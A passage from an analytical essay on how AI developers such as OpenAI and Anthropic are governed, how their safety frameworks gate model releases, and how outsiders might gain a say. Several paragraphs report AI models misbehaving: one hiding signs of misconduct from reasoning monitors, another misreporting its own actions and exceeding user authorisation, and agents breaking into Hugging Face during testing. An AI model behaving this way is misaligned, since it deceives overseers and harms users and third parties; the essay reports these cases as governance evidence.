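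OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a profit-making subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and control of the board.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have gone to court to stop the change, because they oversee charities on the public's behalf. They agreed not to oppose it on several conditions:

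- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' returns.
- Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors, including the chair of its safety committee, who were not on the company's board.
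- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The rule on safety is stricter than the ordinary duty of a PBC's directors, who may give returns as much weight as they think reasonable. In the invented case, leaving out the owners' gains changes a general release from +4 to −6 and a vetted release from +6 to 0. Directors who counted the remaining groups equally would reject the general release and have no preference between a vetted release and none. But the directors would usually decide for themselves which parts of a release concern safety and which are ordinary business.

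The Foundation is a trustee body under Pitkin's two tests because its directors appoint their own successors. Neither OpenAI's customers nor the infrastructure operators can choose or remove the directors. The Foundation also owns shares, so it gains if the company does well, although it must spend the money on charitable purposes.

The condition about separate directors addresses a weakness in this arrangement. When OpenAI reorganised, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. A Foundation director who thought the company's board had released a model recklessly would usually have been judging a decision she had helped make. Two independent directors can't outvote the others, but they can object without criticising their own vote.

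The attorneys general of Delaware and California provide some public accountability that an ordinary trustee body lacks. Voters elect them, and they can take a charity to court. But they don't choose OpenAI's directors, and people outside those two states can't vote for them. Their connection to the affected public is remote, like that of the president's appointees at COMSAT.

OpenAI could also try to renegotiate the conditions. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who expected the company to ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, OpenAI has since delayed its share sale, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the delay to safety concerns.

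### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It is also a PBC, and its stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for the long-term good of humanity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the American securities regulator in October, describes five classes of shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove most of the directors but carries no claim on profits and no general vote.

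The trust gained this power gradually. At first it could elect one of five directors, and this was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). As Zinner explains, it has had the right to elect four of seven since February 2026. One of those four seats requires additional approval. If that approval comes from outside the trust, the trust can fill only three seats on its own, one short of a majority.

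A right to elect a majority also has little effect if the trust leaves a seat empty. On 7 October 2026, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that a director whom the trust would have to replace had resigned in May and that the seat was still vacant. The trust had chosen three of the remaining directors and shareholders had chosen the other three. Because the chief executive could break most ties, the trust's directors would have lost most votes that split along those lines. Boards seldom divide this way, but the trust had gone more than four months without the majority it was entitled to elect.

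The trust has five positions for trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. According to Zinner, the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote for one-year terms, renewable without limit. Before appointing someone, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. She therefore hears about a proposed trustee before the appointment and can object, but she cannot veto it.

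The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company wants them to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. This expertise may help them understand how a release would affect a power grid. But power companies, hospitals and members of the public do not choose any of the trustees, so the trust is a clear example of a trustee body.

Members of the affected public, such as a hospital, have no standing to sue Anthropic's trustees, even though they are part of the "humanity" that the company's purpose refers to. Most private trusts have beneficiaries who can sue a trustee, but Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named people. Under the trust agreement, the company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

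The trust also has no direct control over releases. It appoints directors but doesn't set the company's strategy, and it can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected or replace them with people who would vote against it. Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Without such notice, the trustees might not learn of a decision in time to replace directors and affect it.

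### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven co-founders control the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. They jointly own Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including that election. Holders of Class A shares, the kind the public can buy, split the other 49.9%. If Anthropic issues more Class A shares, the founders' percentage stays the same.

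Anthropic's founders have far more voting power than their money would give them. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each held more than 240 million Class A shares at the end of September, or about 1.7 billion between them. That is roughly 9% of the company, based on the share count implied by its proposed valuation. They also vote those shares separately from the Class F share.

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven control it. If they can't form a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A shareholders' vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore doesn't control Anthropic the way Zuckerberg controls Meta. But as founders leave, fewer people make up a majority. If only three remained, two of them could direct a majority of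 the general vote.

If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F share without payment. Class A shareholders would then elect the three other directors. Their influence would be limited, however, because the board would also split into three groups with three-year terms. Shareholders could replace only some of their directors each year, and under Delaware's default rule they could remove a director mid-term only for cause.

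Class F gives votes to insiders who are also owners, two of whom are the company's top executives, so it doesn't represent anyone outside the company. Its effect on outsiders depends on what the founders want. Because investors can't remove them, founders who fear a dangerous release can accept lower profits to avoid it, but founders can also release too much and keep their seats.

Public investors bought about $81 billion of shares on these terms, even though Anthropic had warned them that they could not decide an election "regardless of how they vote". This weakens the argument that shareholders need the vote because they have no other protection. Shareholders in a listed company can sell, and many are evidently willing to invest without control. They might not invest in a company controlled by the infrastructure operators, however, because the operators, unlike founders with billions of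 dollars in Anthropic's shares, would have nothing to lose if the price fell.

### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

Anthropic employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which have no claim on profits and carry votes only on "certain limited matters". The front page of the company's filing doesn't list those matters. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a plan for employees' shares to break ties on some corporate issues.

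Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blog post about the October filing, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. On this reading, the employees' Class E shares would break ties between the founders and the trust. This also fits the rule that Anthropic cancels the employees' shares along with the founders' share. If Class E were meant to give staff a lasting voice, there would be no obvious reason to cancel it when the founders leave.

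But this evidence is circumstantial, and the charter in force before the listing suggests the opposite. According to loops, that charter had no provision for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's shares into ordinary ones required the trust's own consent as well as large majorities of other shareholders. Delaware law also gives holders of a class of shares a separate vote on charter amendments that would damage their special rights. Libnanews reports that Class T still has its own conditions for amendment after the listing, but doesn't specify them.

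Shareholders might still have been able to end the trust by a vote, even though the charter didn't mention one. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust. Fortune described a paper that made a similar claim about a supermajority of investors. loops suspected that the mechanism was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

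Mowshowitz's reading is plausible but unconfirmed. "Overrule" could mean that founders and employees can cancel one appointment, change the trust's powers or abolish the trust. If they could do any of these without the trust's consent, the trustees would need the support of either the founders or the employees to win a serious dispute.

The employees would then have more influence than one would expect from their limited votes. German employee representatives usually lose when shareholders vote together, but Anthropic's staff could decide the outcome whenever the founders and the trust disagreed. It isn't obvious which side they would take. Some joined because they worry about dangerous AI, but many also own ordinary shares, whose price could fall if the company held back a profitable model.

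Class E is closer to a referendum than to codetermination, because employees vote on particular matters themselves instead of electing someone to vote on the company's decisions. They have no votes in the general election of three directors, where the founders' share and the Class A shares carry all the votes. Class E also gives the vote to the non-owners who need it least. Employees have contracts, employment law and other job offers to protect them, while the hospital in the earlier example can only sue after an attack.

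Anthropic's listing gave outsiders one new opportunity, because shareholders in a listed PBC can sue its directors if they hold $2 million of its shares. In an unlisted PBC, they need 2% of the company, which would have cost about $19 billion at the $965 billion valuation investors gave Anthropic in May 2026. At the offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. A hospital association could afford that, but it would have to sue as a shareholder, and it would probably lose if the directors had considered the hospitals' interests and made an informed choice.

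## How do managers decide on a model release today?

A hospital that fears attackers will use a new AI model against it can't choose the developer's directors and would struggle to win a case against them, so it depends on how the developer's executives decide what to release. At OpenAI the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and at Anthropic the chief executive and one other officer make it. Both companies assess their models under a safety framework, a set of published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. In 2026 managers restricted or withheld several models, so they sometimes act in outsiders' interests. But managers also draft the rules and judge whether a model meets them, and in February Anthropic withdrew one of its main promises.

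### What the tests look for

Suppose the company in the invented case has finished training its flaw-finding model and follows OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because an attacker may find a way around refusals. They compare the results with warning scores they chose in advance. If they need more evidence, they can bring in outside specialists to probe the model. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release.

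These tests check for harm to people outside the company, but only on a very large scale. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that closed one hospital for a week would fall far below that threshold, although OpenAI has other safety measures for lesser harms.

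OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules, uses a much lower threshold. It covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The failure of a regional power grid could meet this threshold but not the higher one.

The infrastructure operators would have less assurance at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets thresholds for four dangers:

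- a model that helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons
- a model that helps well-funded teams to make new weapons of this kind
- AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them
- AI that automates research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

None of the four thresholds is specifically for cyberattacks, so a model that was excellent at finding software flaws but ordinary at everything else might cross none of them. Anthropic can still add other dangers to its risk assessments, and it has separate rules on how customers may use its models.

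At both companies, the people who run the tests write reports for more senior colleagues. They can warn of danger, but neither framework lets them stop a release.

### Choosing safeguards and users

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for each danger. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and using flaws that matter in practice. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. Models at the High level need adequate safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development because they could do damage before release.

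A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold. It then reads a second report on the proposed safeguards, which might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what users do, and limiting some functions to people the company trusts. The group can ask for more tests, or recommend release, stronger safeguards or narrower access. It tries to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so the company's commercial interests already have some weight.

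The choice of users also determines which outsiders end up worse off. In the invented case, a vetted release protects the infrastructure operators but leaves the small organisations worse off than a general release would. OpenAI's report on safeguards has to describe the ways severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains, but it doesn't have to estimate what a clinic loses when it fails the vetting.

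Anthropic's procedure leaves more room to consider that loss. The company must explain in its risk reports whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks, and the clinic's use of the model could count as a benefit. But this requires the same open-ended balancing that directors of a public benefit corporation do.

Both companies can also take competitors into account. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the rival has done this and conclude that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

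### Who signs off

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts |
| Who makes the decision | The chief executive or a designated person | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What the board can do | Reverse the decision | Approve or reject it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing |
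| Who can change the framework | The chief executive or a designated person, after the advisory group's recommendation | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

OpenAI's advisory group depends on the person it advises. The chief executive or a designated person appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can make a decision without it. Under the framework, the group can't "filibuster", so it can't block a release by withholding its recommendation.

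The main check on the chief executive is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024. OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major model releases. Peters, in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*, reported that it would have the authority to delay launches over safety concerns. The *Preparedness Framework* allows the committee to review decisions and demand reports, and allows the board to reverse a decision or order a different course. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors.

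The committee can stop a release, but the framework doesn't require it to approve each one. If its members do nothing, the chief executive's decision stands. They therefore need to hear about a dangerous model early enough to act. By the time the board reverses a release, attackers may already have used the model to find flaws.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether the company can go ahead with its plans. They then send the report and their decision to the board and the trust. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so they may not coincide with a release. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

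Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but that its models add little to the danger because competitors' models are already creating it. If this comparison plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead, the two executives can't approve the report alone, and the board and the trust must approve it too. The operators and the clinics don't vote on it, but their chances improve if more people have to agree. The rule's weakness is that the policy lets the Responsible Scaling Officer interpret "major role", so one of the two executives whose power the rule limits will often decide whether it applies.

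Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. They can't block a release, and because Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of sending them the report, they may publish after the executives have decided. Their criticism would still give the trustees a source of information other than management.

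Anthropic's employees have some influence too. At least 200 of them receive each risk report in full, and staff can report violations of the policy anonymously. The company has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. An engineer who thought the managers had ignored the infrastructure operators could say so, but the operators would depend on someone they don't know choosing to speak up.

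Google DeepMind assigns the decision to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reached a warning level needed a response plan approved by internal bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A committee may be harder for one enthusiastic executive to sway, but the people at risk from a release don't choose the committee's members.

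### GPT-6 Astra: a release with one part held back

OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was much like the invented one. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

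Further tests removed most of the doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer underneath. In another test, it used two unknown flaws in V8, a widely used browser component. OpenAI began reporting these two flaws to V8's maintainers, which helps anyone who uses the software, including people who are not OpenAI's customers.

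OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but withheld its most dangerous functions from the standard version. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that this version refuses advanced cybersecurity work, such as writing a program to prove that a flaw is exploitable. A small group of testers got access to those functions, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This gives small organisations more access than the vetted release in the invented case, because a clinic can use the model for everything else. It still can't use Astra's full abilities to check its own systems.

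OpenAI's evidence that the safeguards work is encouraging but comes from its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate monitoring to catch the requests that Astra does not refuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at hiding signs of misconduct from the systems that read its reasoning, at least when testers told it to try.

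OpenAI's 2025 framework left the safeguards for Critical models unfinished. OpenAI was supposed to halt development of any such model until it had specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September it announced both that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's managers were therefore deciding what a safe release required while they had a valuable model to release.

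The managers may have decided well, but outsiders had no finished standard to check the decision against. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* mentions the Safety and Security Committee, so readers can't tell from these documents whether anyone outside management examined the decision.

OpenAI had several reasons to be careful. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited that incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. Another attack would have damaged OpenAI's reputation and could have led to lawsuits. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI aims to use to meet its legal obligations, also rules out releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

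All of these motives gave OpenAI's managers reason to restrict Astra's cyber functions, so we can't tell from the decision how much they cared about the infrastructure operators for their own sake. OpenAI also didn't have to sacrifice much. It accepted some delay and expected its safeguards to interrupt some customers' legitimate work, but it could sell most of the model's functions within a month of the first warning.

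### Two models that companies delayed or shelved

OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had planned to release in October 2026. The model was better at finishing complex tasks, but Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in tests it did not always accurately describe what it had done and sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

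Customers had the most obvious interest in this decision. A business that asks a model to update its accounts needs to know what the model changed. Even a company that cared only about sales might withhold a product that misreports its own work. Outsiders also benefited. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes tried to use external tools and services when this could be unsafe. An agent that enters another organisation's systems without permission can harm people who have never used it.

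The timing suggests that reputation mattered too. Another OpenAI model had gained access to an Australian health database, and Sam Altman had just supported calls for the industry to slow down. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch a day before its annual developer conference. It was awkward to have no new model to show developers, but releasing one that OpenAI's own tests had found to be more deceptive could have done more damage to its reputation.

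This is better evidence of restraint than the first Astra release, since OpenAI cancelled a planned product. The loss was limited, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and intended to use the underlying model in later versions. The decision also shows that managers can apply a higher standard than their framework demands, because Jain's explanation was about honesty and staying within instructions, while OpenAI's published thresholds concern catastrophic abilities.

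Less is known about Meta's case. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg had cited the delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together. The delay may have protected the public, but it was also a useful example for Zuckerberg, who wanted companies to keep making these decisions themselves. Because he controls Meta's board, he was equally free to release the model without delay.

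### Anthropic's change to its pledge

The decisions on Astra and Muse were about single models, but in February 2026 Anthropic changed its rule for future ones. In its 2024 policy it had reaffirmed a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if the company could not immediately put the required safeguards in place, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime, so the commitment was never quite a promise to stop at once. But it applied regardless of what competitors did.

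The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now commits to a delay only if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all its relevant competitors already have strong safeguards that it has yet to match.

Both commitments cover only models the policy calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. The flaw-finding model in the invented case could be very dangerous to power grids and still fall far short of this definition.

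Anthropic argued that one company can't control the total risk. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is reasonable when a competitor has already released a similar model. Suppose the infrastructure operators have lost nine points because of a rival's general release and would lose only one more from a second. Holding the second model back would spare the operators that one point but deprive its customers of six. If neither company has released anything but each expects the other to, both may go ahead on the grounds that the damage is coming anyway. The operators then lose points they would have kept if each company had waited for the other.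 A rule that depends on competitors' behaviour is therefore safer if it requires evidence of what they have done, as OpenAI's does, rather than just a forecast.

The change also removed a commercial risk for Anthropic, which might otherwise have had to stop selling its best models while its rivals kept selling theirs. Its published reasons are about safety, and readers can't tell from them how much money mattered. Anthropic still says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations, and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Like a constituency statute, this policy allows managers to protect outsiders but doesn't require them to.

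Outsiders did gain something from the new policy, because Anthropic must now acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that this lets the company signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high while proceeding anyway. Legislators and the operators could use such a warning. However, they could not have used it to hold Anthropic to its old pledge, because the board can change the policy and only has to consult the trust.

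### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement on how the companies should supervise themselves. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The agreement is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it.

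The auditor could fill a gap in the present procedures. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it decides that a model warrants them, and about once a year Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures. A permanent auditor with access to internal records could find problems that outsiders cannot, such as a test that staff skipped or a warning from the advisory group that never reached the board.

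But an auditor of internal controls checks whether the company followed its process. If the managers in the invented case had estimated the operators' loss honestly and released the model anyway, the auditor might find nothing wrong. How much an audit helps the operators also depends on who hires the auditor and whether the findings become public, since an auditor who reports only to management gives the operators nothing they can use.

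The board committee would change little at OpenAI, which already has one. In a company without one, it would make particular directors responsible for safety, and they would find it harder to claim later that nobody had told them about a danger. The committee's independence would depend on who can remove its members. At Meta, Zuckerberg can remove them, so a committee that wanted to stop a release he favoured would have to persuade him.

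## How could outsiders get a direct say over a release?

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether to release a model, and the hospitals and power companies that a release may endanger have no vote. Researchers have proposed several ways to give outsiders a say. Affected groups could elect some of the company's directors, an outside board could hold a veto, a panel of ordinary citizens could decide, or the company could defer to a standing council of experts and members of the public.

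| Design | Who chooses the members | Power over a release | What members would see | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats on the company's board | Registered organisations in each affected group | A vote alongside the other directors | Whatever directors see | Days |
| Outside board | The company at first, then usually the board itself | A veto, if a contract grants one | What the company shares | Days to two months |
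| Panel drawn by lot | Chance, or a random sample of the public that votes on nominees | Decides, or elects those who decide | A briefing, unless the rules grant more | Weeks for a standing panel, months for a new one |
| Stakeholder council | Not specified | Advice or a binding decision | Not specified | Days to weeks, if the council is permanent |

The times are rough estimates. For comparison, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after it first warned that the model might have reached the Critical level. A process that took longer than that would have delayed the release or finished after it.

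### Seats on the company's board

In the invented case, the customers, the infrastructure operators and the small organisations could each elect one director. These directors would see the same test results as the rest of the board and could meet at short notice. No other design gives outsiders so much information so quickly.

But a board seat gives a say over a release only if the board votes on releases, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's rules normally require this. The operators would also need a rule requiring the board to vote on the release of every sufficiently dangerous model. Even then, the other directors could outvote theirs.

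Deciding who should have a say is much easier when the harm has a boundary. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) describes an Indian law of 2013 on the compulsory purchase of land. If the land is for a private company to use for a public purpose, 80% of the affected families must consent. The families decide directly, without electing representatives, and officials can list them because the land has a defined boundary.

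The harm from the invented company's model has no such boundaries. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) ask whether everyone is a stakeholder in a public-facing AI system. Letting only organisations register to vote avoids this question.

### An outside board with a veto

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company faces if it wants an outside body to reduce the risks of its models. Such a board could review individual releases and might be able to veto or delay them. Schuett and his co-authors list the veto as an option but do not recommend it to every company, and they expect many companies to oppose a board with binding powers.

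The infrastructure operators would have direct representation only if they elected some of the board's members. The company's directors, or a committee set up for the purpose, usually appoint the first members, and the board then appoints their successors. This keeps the company from gradually filling the board with its friends, but it also means that affected people can neither choose nor remove members.

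A veto also needs legal force. If the board is a separate legal entity, the company can agree by contract to follow its decisions. But as Schuett and colleagues point out, the board cannot physically stop the company, and the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is liability for breach of contract. If a release would earn $500 million and the penalty were $50 million, the company could pay and release the model anyway. The contract might also let the company's directors overrule a veto, for instance by the same majority the outside board reached.

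The board would depend on the company for most of its information. Managers could leave out a bad test result, send it late or bury it in a long document. Schuett and colleagues suggest that board members check what managers tell them against other sources, such as internal auditors and trusted employees. A member could also attend meetings of the team building the model.

Managers have a good reason to withhold some findings, because a description of an unrepaired flaw is useful to attackers. But to vote, the board needs to know what kind of system is vulnerable, how reliably the model can break in and how long repairs will take, not how to carry out the attack. One or two members with security clearance could inspect the evidence and confirm to the rest that the summary is accurate.

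How quickly an outside board can act depends on the rules for calling a meeting. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, requires eight weeks' notice for a meeting in person but usually only two days for a remote one. Google's short-lived AI council planned to meet four times a year, and the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers, had two official meetings a year. If a board met this rarely, an AI company might have to wait months for its next meeting.

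The contract therefore has to specify what happens if the board doesn't decide in time. If a missed deadline counts as approval, managers can get a release through by sending the evidence just before the deadline. If it counts as a veto, a few members can block a release by staying away, so that too few are present for a valid vote.

### A panel drawn by lot

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some future models would be too dangerous, at least at first, to release by publishing their weights, which a company can't undo. They also argued that companies could share control over AI in other ways, such as sortition, which means choosing people by lot so that the group resembles the population.

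Their suggestions include three ways to use it:

- Members of the public chosen by lot could themselves form an oversight board.
- A group chosen by lot could elect the board from a list of candidates, whom public officials such as state governors might nominate. Two or three board members could promise to vote as a public poll or a citizens' assembly had decided.
- A trust could hold a golden share, a nominal share that can outvote all the others. A committee chosen by lot, or elected by stakeholders, would run the trust.

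A panel of this kind doesn't fit Pitkin's two tests well, because nobody chooses its members and the people they resemble can't dismiss them. Pitkin had a separate term, descriptive representation, for standing for others by being like them. A board elected by a random sample comes closer to direct representation, especially if a later sample can vote its members out.

Sortition, or choosing people by lot, is the best available answer to the objection that nobody can organise an election among everyone, because the organisers need to reach only a sample. But a sample can miss the people with the most to lose. If one person in a hundred works in power, water or hospital systems, a purely random panel of 100 people has a 37% chance of including none of them. The organisers can reserve places for such groups, but then they have to decide which groups deserve them.

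Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, add that citizens on such a panel often have neither the mandate nor the knowledge to speak for people who aren't on it. The affected public also changes as people find new uses for a model. A panel that met before anyone had used the model on hospital software might not think of hospitals.

Most of the panel's members would know little about software security. They could still serve, as criminal jurors do in cases that depend on expert evidence, but whoever chose the experts would gain power. Letting the panel call its own witnesses, including the operators, would help. Another solution is to elect a specialist board, so that citizens judge candidates instead of test results. The officials who nominate the candidates would then have the most influence, and a company that wanted to capture the board would lobby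 them.

Large panels are also bad at keeping secrets. If each member independently had a 1% chance of leaking a dangerous finding, a panel of 100 would have a 63% chance of at least one leak, compared with about 5% for a board of five. This is another reason to let the large group elect a small one.

Citizens' assemblies usually meet over several weekends, after weeks of recruiting members and preparing material. They are too slow to decide on a release like Astra's, but they could settle a general rule, such as how many days defenders should have to repair their systems before a model goes on general sale. A standing panel could then check whether a release followed the rule.

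### A council, juries and an emergency brake

The Collective Intelligence Project works on ways for the public to take part in decisions about technology. Its paper *Shared Code* proposes a set of smaller reforms that AI companies can combine. The central proposal is a stakeholder council with a changing membership of experts and members of the public. A company could send the council its most contentious questions. The council might hold a seat on the company's board, or it might have a contract with the company, as Meta's Oversight Board does.

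*Shared Code* leaves open whether the council's decisions would bind the company, who would choose its members and what they would see. Depending on the answers, the council could provide direct representation or only consultation.

The proposal also includes evaluation juries, in which specialists would score the severity of particular test results. A jury could help judge whether a result is bad enough to cross a threshold, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's managers now decide themselves. It would see real evidence and could probably report within days, but it would have no vote on the release.

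The golden share in *Shared Code* is narrower than the one Seger and colleagues describe. An outside organisation would hold it and could stop the company only for specified violations of the company's mission. If the charter listed "a general release before operators have had 60 days to make repairs" as a violation, the operators' protection would no longer depend on how managers weighed the operators' interests against others. But the holder would need to learn of a planned release in time to stop it, and someone would have to write the list of violations before knowing what future models could do.

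The Collective Intelligence Project also wants employees to have more power. It cites Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology firm that gave employees shares with ten times the usual votes. But it admits that employees can't always be relied on to act in the public interest when they stand to become rich. Evidence also suggests that employee directors have modest effects.

### How the voting rule can decide the release

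Suppose the company in the invented case sets up an outside panel on which the customers, the infrastructure operators and the small organisations have one vote each and the owners have none. The panel considers a general release (A), a vetted release (B) and no release (C). Customers rank the options A, B, C; operators, B, C, A; and small organisations, C, A, B.

Without the owners, majorities still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as they did on the nine-seat board, because customers rank the options the same way owners do.

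Under a fixed agenda, the panel votes on two options, then chooses between the winner and the third. This produces a decision because it leaves out one of these three comparisons. The result also depends on whether members vote for the option they prefer each time or plan ahead.

| First vote | Option that enters last | Result if members vote for what they prefer | Result if members plan ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
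| B or C | A | A | C |
| A or C | B | B | A |
| A or B | C | C | B |

When members simply vote for what they prefer, the last option on the agenda wins. Putting A last favours customers, putting B last favours operators, and putting C last favours small organisations.

Planning ahead changes this. If the first vote is between B and C, the operators can see that B would then lose to A, their worst outcome. So although they prefer B to C, they do better to vote for C. Their votes and those of the small organisations give C a majority, and C then beats A.

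Many committees first settle the details of a proposal and then vote on whether to adopt it. Here that means choosing between A and B and then voting on whether to release the model at all. Either group can benefit from this procedure without controlling the chair. If members vote straightforwardly, it leads to no release, which suits the small organisations. If they plan ahead, it leads to the vetted release, which suits the operators.

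With a veto, by contrast, the company decides what to propose and the panel can only accept or block it. If a majority is enough to block, the operators and the small organisations will block a general release, but the customers and the operators will let a vetted release through. The owners gain six points from a vetted release and nothing from no release, so managers who follow the owners' interests will propose the vetted one. The panel never has to choose between A and B, so the circle of votes never starts.

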